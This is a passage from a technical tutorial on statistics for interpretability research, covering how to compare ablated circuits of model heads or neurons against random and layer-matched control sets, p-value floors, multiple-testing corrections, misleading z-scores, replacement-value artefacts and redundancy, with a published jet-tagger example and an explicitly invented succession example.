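With 100 genes and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95. The true standard error is therefore √5.95 ≈ 2.44 times the apparent one, and a set that appears to be 3 standard errors above the rest (p = 0.001) is only 1.23 above (p = 0.11).

CAMERA, a competitive test that Wu and Smyth introduced in 2012, builds this correction in. As *A comparative study of topology-based pathway enrichment analysis methods* describes it, CAMERA compares the average result inside a set with the average outside it. With N genes in total and s as the standard deviation of the results for single genes, the standard error of the difference is:

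s × √[(1 + (m − 1)ρ)/m + 1/(N − m)]

The factor applies only to the genes inside the set. The genes outside are so numerous that their average is stable anyway.

The correction depends heavily on ρ. For 100 genes, the factor is 1.99 at ρ = 0.01 and 5.95 at ρ = 0.05. *RNA-seq analysis is easy as 1-2-3 with limma, Glimma and edgeR*, a tutorial for the software that includes CAMERA, gives a default of 0.01, though users can also estimate ρ from their data. *Dietary Responses in the Diabetic Brain* (2026) ran the test at both 0.01 and 0.05, which is a sensible check.

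The correction also reduces statistical power. *Recurrent functional misinterpretation of RNA-seq data caused by sample-specific gene length bias* applied CAMERA to seven datasets in which an uncorrected test had found one true set and one false one. CAMERA removed the false set in all seven but missed the true set in two.

### Linked components and random ones

Ablating each set as a whole avoids part of this problem, unlike a t-test that compares the separate scores of 26 circuit heads with those of the other 118.

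Ranking whole sets can still inflate significance, because the members of a circuit pass information to one another, while the members of a random set mostly don't. Heads linked in this way tend to matter for the same tasks, so ablating a linked set will do little damage on most tasks and a lot on a few. The damage from ablating a random set will vary less across tasks. On any particular task, a linked set with no special role in that task is therefore more likely than a random set to have an extreme effect.

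The variance factor roughly measures the size of the problem. For a set of 26 heads whose effects have an average correlation of 0.1 across tasks, the factor is 1 + 25 × 0.1 = 3.5, so the set's total effect has 1.87 times the standard deviation of a random set's. If the effects are additive and normally distributed, with the same mean for both kinds of set, about 19% of irrelevant linked sets will have a larger total effect than 95% of random sets.

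The choice of baseline matters most when a method selects heads because they act together. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) grouped heads that tended to attend to the same inputs, then compared ablating one group with ablating the same number of random heads. The random heads did not have the same tendency to act together. Comparing the group with the other groups the method found would be stricter, but Xu considered only 4 to 12 groups per model, too few for a small p-value.

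Another solution is to keep the set intact and randomise something else. In gene-set testing, shuffling the patients' labels preserves the correlations within each gene set. *Quantitative set analysis for gene expression* calls this approach straightforward but warns that it works poorly with fewer than about seven samples per group, because so few shuffles are possible. Shuffling labels also replaces the competitive null with the hypothesis that no gene anywhere differs. In 2021, Fulcher and colleagues likewise kept the gene set and randomised the phenotype, the trait compared with gene activity.

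For a circuit, the closest equivalent to a phenotype is the task. A tester could measure the candidate's percentile among random sets on the target task, then on 99 unrelated tasks. Suppose the candidate beats 97% of random sets on the target task but ranks at least as high on 20 of the others. Its p-value among tasks is then 21/100, or 0.21, so its high rank on the target task is unremarkable. Researchers rarely do this, probably because finding 99 suitable tasks is much harder than drawing 99 random sets.

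### The formula and its floor

Suppose a tester draws B control sets, and b of them do at least as much damage as the candidate, counting ties. The p-value is:

p = (b + 1) / (B + 1)

The 1s count the candidate as one of the draws. Under the null hypothesis, the candidate is no different from a control, so it is equally likely to take any of the B + 1 places in the ranking. The chance that it ranks in the top b + 1 is therefore (b + 1)/(B + 1). Ties can only make the test more conservative.

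Without the 1s, the formula would give b/B, which is too small. With 100 controls and a threshold of 0.01, a candidate would pass if at most one control matched it. 2 in every 101 random picks would pass, about twice as many as should. The uncorrected formula can also give a p-value of exactly zero, which no finite number of random draws can justify. Shi and colleagues used this formula to test whether the model's performance without the circuit is still related to its performance with it. They shuffled the scores across prompts and reported a p-value of 0.000 for the Greater-Than circuit.

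Because b can't be negative, the p-value can't go below 1/(B + 1), however much damage the candidate does:

| Control sets | Smallest possible p | Most tests that can pass Bonferroni at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.167 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0 |
| 19 | 0.050 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 5 |
| 320 | 0.0031 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 50 |

Xu used five controls per test. One condition for passing was that at most one control (20%) raised the loss as much as the candidate did. A random pick would meet that condition a third of the time, since it would only have to rank first or second out of six. The full rule is stricter, because Xu also required damage in the right direction on three measures and a large gap on at least one. In the four tests that passed, the candidate outranked all five controls, but even that gives a p-value of 1/6, or 0.167.

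In the same study, the floor changes one conclusion. Xu sorted texts into four groups according to which parts of OLMoE processed them, and scored how well clusters of heads within a group matched known types of head. The best group scored 0.191. Ten random sortings averaged 0.085, and none scored above 0.151. Xu reported that the share of random sortings reaching the observed score was 0.00, and called the signal statistically real. By the formula, p is 1/11, or 0.09. Xu's finding may well be right, but ten random sortings can't establish it at the 0.05 level by rank alone.

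More controls also make the p-value more precise. If the true proportion of sets that match the candidate is 5%, the standard error of the estimate is 2.2 percentage points with 100 controls and 0.7 with 1,000. The tester should fix the number of controls in advance, because adding them in batches and stopping as soon as p falls below 0.05 gives the candidate several chances to pass.

### Correcting several tests at once

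The floor matters more when a study includes several tests. Holm's correction is a less strict version of Bonferroni's that gives the same protection: if all the null hypotheses are true, the chance of rejecting any of them is at most 5%, even if the tests are not independent. With 16 tests, it works like this:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/16, the next with 0.05/15, the next with 0.05/14, and so on.
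3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold. Reject every null hypothesis before that point.

To pass this test, Wilam's ablation experiment needed almost all of its 320 random control sets. For each Python construct, Wilam selected the 7,373 neurons (5%) that responded to it most strongly. In 16 constructs, the grammar fixes what some of the following tokens must be, so Wilam could zero the selected neurons and measure the loss at those positions. At the end of the main training run, zeroing the selected neurons raised the loss more than zeroing any of the random sets for 8 of the 16 constructs.

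Each of those eight has p = 1/321, or 0.003115. The strictest Holm threshold is 0.05/16, or 0.003125, so they pass narrowly. With 300 controls, the smallest possible p-value would have been 0.0033, and no construct could have passed, even if it beat every control. After eight rejections, the threshold for the ninth p-value is 0.05/8, or 0.00625. A construct that only one random set matched would therefore have passed too, at 2/321, or 0.0062.

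Wilam's main claim does not rely on these separate tests. It treats the construct as the sampling unit and uses a sign test. At the end of the run, the selected neurons did more damage than the average random set for 14 of the 16 constructs, and the median gap was 0.40 nats. If each construct had an even chance of coming out above the average, the probability of at least 14 would be:

(120 + 16 + 1) / 2¹⁶ ≈ 0.002

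The numerator counts the ways to get 14, 15 or 16 successes. This p-value could be too high or too low. A few random sets did enormous damage, which pulls the average up, so a random set falls below it more than half the time and the test is too cautious. But many of the selected neurons serve several constructs, so the 16 results are not independent, which makes the test too lenient.

The result for an early checkpoint is more fragile. With 200 random sets, 12 of the 16 constructs were above the average (p = 0.038). A previous run with 20 random sets put 13 above it, which would give p = 0.011. Moving one construct from above the average to below it more than triples the p-value.

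### The binomial test and what it adds

Shi and colleagues calculated significance differently. They took the candidate as fixed and tested whether it beats at most 90% of all possible control circuits. If its true winning rate were exactly 90%, the number of wins in 100 comparisons would follow a binomial distribution, so the p-value for w wins is:

p = Σ C(100, k) × 0.9ᵏ × 0.1¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k from w to 100

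Here C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose which k comparisons are wins. The sum is 0.058 for 95 wins and 0.024 for 96, which is why they require 96.

The rank formula happens to require the same number. With 96 wins, four controls match the candidate, and p is 5/101, or 0.0495. But the two methods test different hypotheses, and they diverge as the number of controls grows:

| Result | Binomial p (against a 90% winning rate) | Rank p |
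|---|---|---|
| 95 wins out of 100 | 0.058 | 0.059 |
| 96 wins out of 100 | 0.024 | 0.050 |
| 100 wins out of 100 | 0.00003 | 0.010 |
| 920 wins out of 1,000 | about 0.02 | 0.081 |

A candidate that beats 920 of 1,000 random control circuits almost certainly beats more than 90% of all such circuits, so the binomial test rejects its null hypothesis. But about 8% of random circuits would do as well, so the rank test does not reject its own null. With enough controls, nearly every circuit above the 90th percentile passes the binomial test, including the 10% of random circuits that rank that high by chance.

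The binomial p-value therefore measures how sure we can be about the candidate's percentile. Adding controls can make it as small as the tester likes, even if the percentile stays at 92. A reader who takes it for the probability that a random circuit would do as well will overrate the candidate. The binomial test can still support a claim such as "this circuit matters more than 99% of comparable ones", but the tester has to set the winning rate to 99%. The candidate would then need 299 wins in a row to pass at 0.05.

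### Why z-scores and ratios mislead

Many studies report a z-score, which is the candidate's damage minus the average control damage, divided by the standard deviation of the controls. These are Xu's results for the four tests that passed, with damage measured as the rise in loss, in nats:

| Model and text | Candidate | Controls, mean | Controls, standard deviation | Difference | z | Rank p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
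| OLMo, synthetic | 1.85 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 1.25 | 1.8 | 0.167 |
| Pythia, synthetic | 2.69 | 1.47 | 0.60 | 1.22 | 2.1 | 0.167 |
| OLMo, natural | 1.44 | −0.12 | 0.043 | 1.56 | 36.4 | 0.167 |
| Pythia, natural | 0.05 | −0.24 | 0.146 | 0.29 | 1.9 | 0.167 |

The z-score for OLMo on natural text is 36.4, 20 times the one on synthetic text, but the difference from the controls is only a quarter larger. The z-score is so high because the five controls happened to have nearly the same effect. Xu gives the same explanation and warns that the high z-score does not indicate the strongest causal effect in the study.

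A standard deviation from five controls is a rough estimate. Xu treats a z-score beyond 1.8 as meaningful. If control effects followed a bell curve and the standard deviation were known exactly, a random pick would exceed 1.8 about 3.6% of the time. With the standard deviation estimated from five controls, it would do so about 9% of the time, and it could do so on any of three measures.

Drawing more controls does not always make the z-score reliable. In Wilam's experiment, a few random sets included neurons that the model relied on heavily, and the standard deviation kept growing as Wilam drew more sets, so Wilam reported the gap in nats. Suppose 5% of random sets raise the loss by 10 nats, and the rest raise it by about 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The candidate raises it by 0.5. About a third of the time, a tester who draws 20 controls will see none of the high-damage sets and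 will report a z-score of 8. A tester who draws 200 will see about ten of them. The average control damage is then about 0.6, more than the candidate's, and the z-score is about zero. The rank-based p-value hardly changes. It is 1/21, or 0.048, for the first tester and about 11/201, or 0.055, for the second.

Z-scores are also hard to compare across measures, because they depend on how much the controls vary on each one. When Xu ablated Pythia's heads on natural text, the z-score was 1.95 for the loss and −52.5 for the logit of the right token. Xu took the mismatch as a sign that later layers made up for much of the damage. That is possible, but differences in how much the controls vary could also contribute. The raw changes are easier to interpret. The loss rose by 0.05 nats, the logit fell by 3.0, and accuracy fell from 27.9% to 21.1%. The fall in the logit is still hard to judge alone,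 because the model's probabilities stay the same if all the logits fall by the same amount.

The ratio of candidate damage to control damage becomes very large when ablating the controls does almost nothing, and meaningless when ablating them improves performance. In OLMo's natural-text test, candidate damage is 1.44 and control damage is −0.12, which gives a ratio of −12.

### What to report

The most useful figures are the raw difference, the rank and the full set of control results. A report (with invented numbers) could read: "Ablating the five heads lowered accuracy by 31 points on 500 new prompts. The median of 1,000 layer-matched sets lowered it by 4 points, and 12 of the sets lowered it by at least 31 (p = 13/1,001 = 0.013)." Resampling the prompts, or whole templates if the prompts share them, gives an interval that shows how much the difference might change on other prompts.

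The tester should plot one dot per control set beside these numbers so that readers can see whether the controls are bunched together, whether some improve performance, and whether the candidate is beyond the whole main group or only most of it. If a few controls did as much damage as the candidate, the tester should list their components, since one head that appears in all 12 of those sets would explain the tail and might be worth studying.

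## How the replacement value and redundancy distort the comparison

Ranks and p-values don't correct for distortions in the ablation effects used to calculate them. Changing the replacement value can alter the candidate's effect by more or less than it alters the controls' effects. Ablation can also miss a real mechanism entirely if another part of the network performs the same function.

### Removing information and adding false information

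*Optimal ablation for interpretability* distinguishes two ways an ablation does harm. Deletion removes the information that the component's output carried about the current prompt, while spoofing adds false information. Suppose a head signals that the repeated name is John, and the tester replaces its output with one from a sentence about Gary. Later components lose the signal about John and receive one about Gary, which conflicts with the rest of their input.

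The study's optimised constant is meant to minimise spoofing. No constant carries information about the prompt, so if zeros do more damage than the best constant, the excess must come from spoofing. The study ablated the heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small one at a time on the two-names task. For the median component, the optimised constant did 11% as much damage as zeros, 33% as much as the mean, and 18% as much as an output from a randomly chosen prompt. For a typical component, then, most of the damage measured with the other three replacements is spoofing.

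The study also compared circuits found by a search with random circuits of similar size (400 to 500 edges), ablating everything outside each circuit. The loss measures how far the predictions depart from the full model's, so lower is better. These are the results for the two-names task in 2024:

| Replacement value | Loss, random circuits | Loss, searched circuit | Gap | Standard deviation, random |
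|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.53 | 0.26 | 4.27 | 0.200 |
| Output from a random prompt | 6.53 | 1.78 | 4.75 | 0.085 |
| Output from the same sentence with other names | 4.26 | 0.19 | 4.07 | 0.049 |
| Optimised constant | 2.72 | 0.18 | 2.55 | 0.024 |

The searched circuit easily beats the random circuits under every rule, but the random baseline more than doubles between the last row and the second. Two random circuits, one scored with optimised constants and the other with outputs from random prompts, would differ by 3.80 purely because the rules were mixed. That is more than the gap of 2.55 between the searched and random circuits in the last row. The optimised constants also give the smallest gap but the largest z-score (101), because random circuits' scores vary so little under that rule.

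The study ran this comparison to address the objection that optimising the constants might work like extra training and make any subgraph do the task. The random circuits still had a loss of 2.72, so optimising the constants was not enough to make them do the task.

The replacement value also affects how the circuit of Wang and colleagues compares with the best alternatives. Under optimised constants, the best circuit of the same size had a 29% lower loss. Under the other replacement rules, even smaller circuits had losses 84–85% lower. The study treats this as evidence for optimised constants, since researchers had worked out that circuit by hand and it presumably contains the important parts. Because this argument assumes the circuit is good, it can't help someone test whether it is.

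### One circuit with many scores

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* tested the same two-names circuit with different ways of ablating the rest of the model. Under the original method, the circuit had preserved 87% of the logit difference. Ablating edges instead of whole heads gave much higher scores, and when the study also restricted the ablation to the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median was well over 100%. Replacing ablated outputs with those from other prompts gave lower scores than replacing them with means. Some combinations gave scores below 0%, which means that the circuit gave the wrong name a higher logit than the correct one.

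Sometimes two rules give different answers, both correct, because they define different tasks. The study examined a small compiled model that outputs, at each position in a string, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection in this model supplies only the positions of the tokens. Zeroing it removes this information, so under that rule the connection belongs to the circuit. Replacing its value with one from another string changes nothing, because the positions are the same in every string, so under that rule the connection doesn't belong. When the study used the same rule to define the correct circuit and to search for it, all three search methods tested recovered the circuit perfectly.

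### When removing everything does less damage

On the two-names and Greater-Than tasks, Shi and colleagues found that with altered prompts, removing the whole model did less damage than removing the circuit. They got this strange result when comparing each circuit with larger and larger random circuits. With zeros, the circuit's advantage shrank steadily as the random circuits grew, as expected, but with altered prompts it stayed constant.

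The likely reason is that replacing every component's output leaves the model in a consistent state. If all the outputs come from a sentence about Sarah, Jamie and April, the model computes what it would for that input. Nothing in that sentence favors Mary over John, so the logit difference should be near zero. If the tester replaces only the circuit's outputs, the other components still process the original sentence, and the model combines signals from both. It may then give a higher logit to John, whose name appears twice in the original.

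Shi and colleagues measured damage as the squared distance from the full model's score. With a full-model difference of 3.56, a fall to zero counts as 3.56², or 12.7, while a hypothetical fall to −1 counts as 4.56², or 20.8. Reversing the preference therefore counts as more damage than eliminating it. Shi and colleagues did not test whether this explains their result, which they attributed to artefacts of the dataset. They concluded that knocking out a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

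Another experiment in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* confirms that a model with all its activations replaced scores differently under each replacement rule. A Pythia model had to name which of three sports an athlete plays. Replacing all its activations with means gave an accuracy of about 33%, the rate for guessing. Replacing them with activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport gave 0%, because the model named the other athlete's sport.

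The damage done by control sets therefore need not grow with their size. Some controls may do more damage than ablating the whole model, only because they leave the model with signals from two prompts. The tester should ablate the whole model under the same rule and mark the result on the plot of control effects. Reporting the raw logit difference also helps, because it shows whether ablating a set removed the model's preference for the right name or reversed it.

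### When the replacement values contain the answer

A replacement value can also retain the information that the ablation is supposed to remove. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) studied flyvis, a simulated fly visual system that other researchers had wired according to the connectome and trained to estimate motion in videos. The model has 604 classes of connection, one for each pair of connected cell types. Dhawan kept a small set of these classes, ablated the rest, and tested the model on eight clips of moving stripes. A set passed if the model still gave roughly the same direction and strength of motion on at least six clips.

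When the current through each ablated connection was set to zero, a search that added one connection class at a time found no passing set of up to 60 classes in any of ten models. Dhawan then replaced each ablated connection's current with its average over the same clip, and 16 of 20 searches found a passing set, with a median size of 4.5 classes. But 13 of those 16 sets contained no route from the light-sensitive cells to the output.

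These "circuits" had no access to the clip. They passed because a connection's average current differs between a clip moving left and a clip moving right, so the replacement values carried information about the stimulus to the output stage. Comparing them with random sets of connections might not have exposed the problem, since a search can pick whichever connections combine best with the leaked information. A more direct check is to keep no connections, because any performance that remains must then come from the replacement values.

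Dhawan then used averages from clips that moved in other directions. The leak had mattered less for single connections. About 16 of the top 20 connections under the leaky averages were also in the top 20 under the new ones.

The same thing can happen with text. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* computed a separate mean activation for each token position, using prompts of different lengths. Only the longest prompt reaches the last position, so the mean there would be that prompt's own activation. The study pooled the late positions to avoid this.

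### Two pathways that each suffice

Redundancy hides the effect of ablating a single component. Suppose components A and B both copy an input x, which is either 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either A or B is 1. Zeroing one of them leaves the output unchanged, but zeroing both makes it 0 for every input.

In a competitive test, ablating A alone does no damage, and the same is true of nearly all the controls. Ties count against the candidate, so p is close to 1. A and B would easily pass as a pair, but a search that ablates one component at a time gives each a score of zero and never finds the pair. Random controls are also unlikely to reveal it. If A and B are two of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, they make up only one of the 10,296 possible pairs.

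*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination and considers it a main reason incompatible explanations can fit the same network. The name-copying heads in the two-names circuit are a milder case, since other heads compensated for most of the effect of ablating them.

One way to detect redundancy is to measure how far the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects:

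I(A, B) = Δ(A and B) − Δ(A) − Δ(B)

I is the drop in score from ablating both components together, minus the drops from ablating each alone. If the behaviour is worth 100 points, the redundant pair has I = 100 − 0 − 0 = 100. If the output needed both components, I would be 100 − 100 − 100 = −100. If their effects added up, I would be zero. The tester can also calculate I for control pairs, and ablating all 10,296 pairs of heads in a small model is feasible. Checking for redundancy among three heads would require testing 487,344 sets.

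Sufficiency tests detect each pathway but can't say which explanation is right. Keeping only A reproduces every output, and so does keeping only B. Setting one component at a time to a value it would not normally have does separate the explanations:

| Intervention | Actual output | Predicted if only A matters | Predicted if only B matters | Predicted if either suffices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0, set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
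| x = 0, set B to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x = 1, set A to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x = 1, set B to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Only the last explanation matches every row. The first two rows also distinguish A and B from idle components, because setting an idle component to 1 would leave the output at 0. In a language model, the equivalent test is to run an altered prompt, insert the candidate's output from the original prompt, and measure how far the model's answer moves back toward the original. The tester does the same with each control set. A candidate that scored the same as the controls when ablated may clearly outperform them on this test.

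This doesn't work for a backup component that activates only when the main one is missing, since its output on a normal run contains nothing useful. The tester has to ablate the main component first, then test the backup in the damaged model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that when redundancy depends on context, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish between the explanations.

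### Removing one direction

A single layer can contain redundant copies too. Researchers often train a probe to read some quantity from a layer, remove the direction that the probe uses, and treat the fall in performance as a test of whether the model needs that quantity. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why this test fails, using the example of an activation that stores a quantity y twice, h = (y, y). If a probe reads only the first coordinate, removing that coordinate leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y just as well from the second.

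Jiang trained five kinds of small network on three tasks: tracking whether a string has an odd number of 1s, composing permutations, and counting the depth of nested brackets. Each combination was trained four times, giving 60 networks. After Jiang removed one direction from each network, a newly trained probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of them. The quantity was still present in those networks, so neither a large fall in performance nor a small one could show whether the model needed it. A large fall does show that the model uses the removed direction, which is enough if the claim is only about that direction.

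To remove the quantity itself, Jiang trained a probe, removed its direction, trained another, and repeated this until no probe beat chance or 100 of the layer's 128 directions were gone. The controls were random subspaces with the same number of dimensions. Removing the whole probe subspace eliminated 78–98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of the ten combinations of task and network, while removing the random subspaces eliminated at most 3.9%. The earlier single-direction test had missed nearly all of this dependence, because removing one direction eliminated at most 4.9% of the accuracy above chance on the first two tasks.

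The bracket task shows the limits of using random directions as a control. In the transformer, removing 100 probe directions reduced performance by 93%, but removing 100 random ones reduced it by 59%, since little of the layer was left. At 32 directions the reductions were 83% and 4%, a much more useful comparison. Random directions also aren't selected by a search, as the probe directions are. A stricter control would apply the same repeated removal to a quantity that the layer represents but the task doesn't need.

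After the procedure removed 23 directions from one network, a new probe for the quantity performed close to chance, and the model lost no accuracy. That is much better evidence that a model doesn't need a quantity than a null result from removing one direction. But the probes were linear, so the quantity might remain in a form they can't detect.

### Repeating the comparison under a second rule

Candidates and controls need exactly the same replacement rule, including the same altered prompts and data for computing means. If the rule uses optimised constants, the tester has to optimise them separately for each control, with as much training as for the candidate. Constants tuned only for the candidate would put every control at a disadvantage.

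The search should use that rule too, where possible. Dhawan used a gradient-based method to estimate the importance of the fly model's connections. The measured effects of replacing currents with held-out averages had a rank correlation of 0.87 with estimates that assumed the same replacement, but only 0.13 with estimates that assumed replacement with zeros. The mismatched estimates still found about 10 of the 20 most important connections, compared with 13 for the matched ones, so a mismatch harms the estimated effect sizes more than the list of important connections.

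The tester should then repeat the comparison under a second replacement rule with different weaknesses. Zeros and altered prompts make a good pair, because zeros remove what all the prompts share, while altered prompts keep it but can add conflicting information. If the candidate beats the controls only with zeros, it may carry something common to every prompt, such as token positions, rather than the information that determines the answer. If it beats them only with altered prompts, zeros may do so much general damage that no set stands out. The tester should choose the main rule before seeing either result and specify the rule under which the claim holds.

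If ablating the candidate set does no more damage than ablating the controls under either rule, the tester should still ablate the set together with its likely substitutes and try inserting its output into runs on altered prompts. Without those experiments, the result shows only that the model can work without this set when all its other components are intact.

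## Two worked tests, from claim to verdict

These decisions are easier to follow in complete examples, so this section works through two, one published and one invented.

### A published sufficiency claim

*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* studies a small transformer that classifies jets, the narrow sprays of particles from high-energy collisions. It separates jets that come from top quarks from those that come from lighter quarks or gluons. The model has 16 attention heads, four in each of four layers. The study measures performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen top-quark jet gets a higher score than a randomly chosen jet of the other kind. Guessing gives 0.5, and the full model reaches 0.979.

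The study proposes a circuit of six heads. With the other ten heads zeroed, the AUC was 0.953. The study then kept 200 random sets of six heads in the same way. Their mean AUC was 0.869, with a standard deviation of 0.125, and eight of them reached at least 0.953. Counting the circuit as one of the draws gives:

p = (8 + 1) / (200 + 1) = 0.045

z = (0.953 − 0.869) / 0.125 = 0.67

The rank-based p-value is just below 0.05. On a bell curve, a z-score of 0.67 corresponds to a p-value of 0.25, which is far from significant.

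The percentile and the z-score disagree because the random scores don't follow a bell curve. Several random sets scored above 0.93, and others scored below 0.65. If four fifths of the sets scored 0.93 and the rest scored 0.62, the mean and standard deviation would almost exactly match the reported ones. A circuit at 0.953 would beat every one of those sets and still have a z-score of about 0.67, because the standard deviation mostly reflects how far the low-scoring sets fall below the others. A bell curve with the reported mean and standard deviation would also put 15% of random sets above an AUC of 1, which is impossible. Even a perfect circuit would have a z-score of only 1.05. The study was right to report the percentile and leave out a z-test.

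It also reports that the circuit recovers 97.3% of the full model's AUC, but this percentage is measured from zero, and guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Measured from 0.5, the circuit keeps 94% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the average random set keeps 77%.

### How firm the percentile is

Eight sets out of 200 is 4%, which puts the circuit at the 96th percentile. The 95% confidence interval for that share is about 2% to 8%, so the true percentile could be from the 92nd to the 98th. Two more matching sets among the 200 would have raised the p-value to 0.055.

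The study notes that there are only 8,008 ways to choose six heads from 16. Scoring every set would remove the interval, which more sampling would only narrow. With such a full count, the exact p-value is the circuit's rank divided by 8,008 (Phipson and Smyth, 2010, *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*). The study scored 200 random sets on 50,000 jets each. Scoring all 8,008 sets on 5,000 jets each would take about four times as much computation, and the tester could then rescore the sets near 0.953 on all 50,000.

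If the 4% is accurate, about 320 sets of six heads do at least as well as the circuit. The study acknowledges that the circuit isn't unique, but argues that it has merit because it combines a high score with a clear division of labour, in which some heads supply a signal, others relay it and one reads it out. It adds that random sets don't generally have such a structure. But it tested for a division of labour only among the circuit's heads, so nobody knows whether the eight equally good sets have one too.

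### How the study chose the heads and the controls

The researchers zeroed each head in turn, measured how far the model's preference for the right answer fell on 5,000 top-quark jets, and averaged the results over five separately trained models. The six heads with the largest effects became the circuit. Twelve of the 16 heads had significant effects, so significance alone did not determine the cutoff of six. If the researchers had tried one other size before choosing six, a Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold to 0.025, and the circuit would fail the test.

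The study ran these experiments on its test jets unless otherwise stated, so the jets used for the ranking were probably among those later used to score the circuit. I expect this overlap to matter little, because the ranking averages over many jets and five models and uses a different measure from the final test. Scoring the circuit and the random sets on the other 45,000 test jets would show whether the overlap matters.

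Layer matching could change the result more. The random sets came from all 16 heads, whereas the circuit has two heads in the first layer, three in the second and one in the fourth. About 12% of random sets have no first-layer head at all, and these may include many of the failures. Only 96 sets have the same layer profile as the circuit, counting the circuit itself:

6 × 4 × 4 = 96

The tester could run all the layer-matched sets in less than half the time that the 200 random sets took. To pass at the 0.05 level, the circuit would have to rank in the top four. This test is demanding because the average layer-matched set shares 3.5 of its six heads with the circuit.

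The first-layer head L0H1 is worth a separate comparison, because keeping only that head gives an AUC of 0.868, about the same as the average random set of six. A random set includes L0H1 three eighths of the time, so about 75 of the 200 should contain it. If all eight winning sets are among those 75, the circuit's p-value within that group is 9/76, or 0.12. There would then be good evidence that L0H1 matters, but not that the circuit's other five heads are better than five chosen at random.

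### A question about the masking

Another result in the study suggests checking the ablation code. The study also zeroed pairs of circuit heads and measured the same fall in the model's preference for the right answer. Four of the pairs have both heads in one layer. These are their results, with the single-head figures worked out from the sums that the study reports:

| Pair | First head alone | Second head alone | Both |
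|---|---|---|---|
| L0H1 and L0H2 | 1.51 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| L1H3 and L1H0 | 1.50 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| L1H3 and L1H1 | 1.50 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| L1H0 and L1H1 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In every row, zeroing both heads does the same damage as zeroing the second alone. The study attributes this to redundancy. But if each head can do the other's job, removing both should do at least as much damage as removing either one. A more likely explanation is that the code zeroed only one head whenever both were in the same layer. Pairs in different layers don't have this pattern.

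If the sufficiency test used the same code, the 0.953 and the 200 random scores belong to sets of heads other than the ones named. The AUC changed every time the study added another head to the circuit, which is some evidence against this. Anyone with the code could check in minutes by masking all four heads in a layer and seeing whether all four outputs are zero.

If the masking worked, the study supports the claim that keeping these six heads preserves more performance than keeping most other sets of six, in this one trained model and with zeros as the replacement value. It doesn't establish that the circuit preserves more performance than other sets with the same number of heads in each layer.

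### An invented necessity claim

Suppose a researcher claims that five of a language model's 144 attention heads (12 in each of 12 layers) carry out succession, the task of naming the next item in a series. All results in this example are invented.

"Carry out" is too vague to test, so before running any controls, the researcher writes down the main claim that ablating these five heads harms succession more than ablating five other heads from the same layers. The controls come from the same layers because the claim is about what these heads do rather than where they are.

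The researcher ablated all 144 heads one at a time on 500 prompts and kept the five with the largest effects, three in the first layer and two in the fifth. This was the only candidate set. Ablation replaced each head's output with its mean over succession prompts, and the test used 1,000 new prompts.

Ablating the five heads lowers accuracy by 30 points, from 85% to 55%. Resampling the prompt templates gives a 95% interval of 25 to 35 points for this drop, so the heads clearly affect the task. Accuracy also has room to fall further. In Huang's experiments, by contrast, the intact GPT-2 small got 0% of the arithmetic problems right, so damage to arithmetic was visible only in the log-probabilities.

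The researcher then draws 99 sets of five heads from all 144. They lower accuracy by 3 points on average, and none of them reaches 30:

p = (0 + 1) / (99 + 1) = 0.01

This is the smallest p-value possible with 99 controls. Because none of the 99 randomly drawn sets did as much damage, the researcher can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of all such sets would.

The layer-matched controls give a different picture. There are 14,520 sets with three heads from the first layer and two from the fifth, and the researcher draws 99 of them. They lower accuracy by 12 points on average, and six of them reach 30:

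p = (6 + 1) / (99 + 1) = 0.07

The main claim therefore fails at the 0.05 level. Only 0.4% of sets drawn from the whole model have three or more first-layer heads, so the first test mostly compared first-layer heads with later ones. It would be wrong to report the p-value of 0.01 as the main result now, because the researcher had already chosen the layer-matched null as the one that fits the claim.

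A p-value of 0.07 isn't evidence that the five heads are ordinary either. Ablating them did 18 points more damage than ablating the average layer-matched set, and the share of such sets that would do at least as much damage could be from about 2% to 13%. A new run with the number of controls fixed in advance at 999 would narrow that range. If the true share is 6%, the new p-value will probably be close to 0.06, and the extra controls would make it clearer that the heads fail the test.

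Next, the researcher uses the same method to find five-head circuits for five other tasks and ablates each one during the succession task. The losses are 24, 25, 27, 28 and 31 points, an average of 27, so the specificity gap is 3 points. Ablating one of these circuits damages succession more than ablating the succession heads does.

Finally, the researcher repeats the main comparison using outputs from altered prompts as the replacement values. Ablating the candidate now lowers performance by 24 points. Ablating the layer-matched sets lowers it by 10 points on average, and eight of the 99 sets lower it by at least 24. The p-value is 0.09, so the claim still fails under the new replacement rule.

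| Claim | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating the five heads harms succession | 30 points, interval from 25 to 35 | Survives |
| It does more harm than ablating five heads from anywhere in the model | 0 of 99 sets match it, p = 0.01 | Survives |
| It does more harm than ablating five heads from the same layers | 6 of 99 sets match it, p = 0.07 | Not established |
| It harms succession more than ablating other tasks' circuits does | 30 points against an average of 27 | Not supported |
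| The five heads can do the task without the other heads | No test | Untested |

The researcher can still accurately report that ablating these five heads lowered accuracy on succession by 30 points, more than ablating any of 99 random sets did, but that ablating 6 of 99 layer-matched sets lowered it as much.

The three first-layer heads may be causing most of the damage, so the researcher could next ablate the two fifth-layer heads alone and compare the damage with that from each of the 66 pairs in that layer. The first results suggested this claim, so it should be tested on new prompts.

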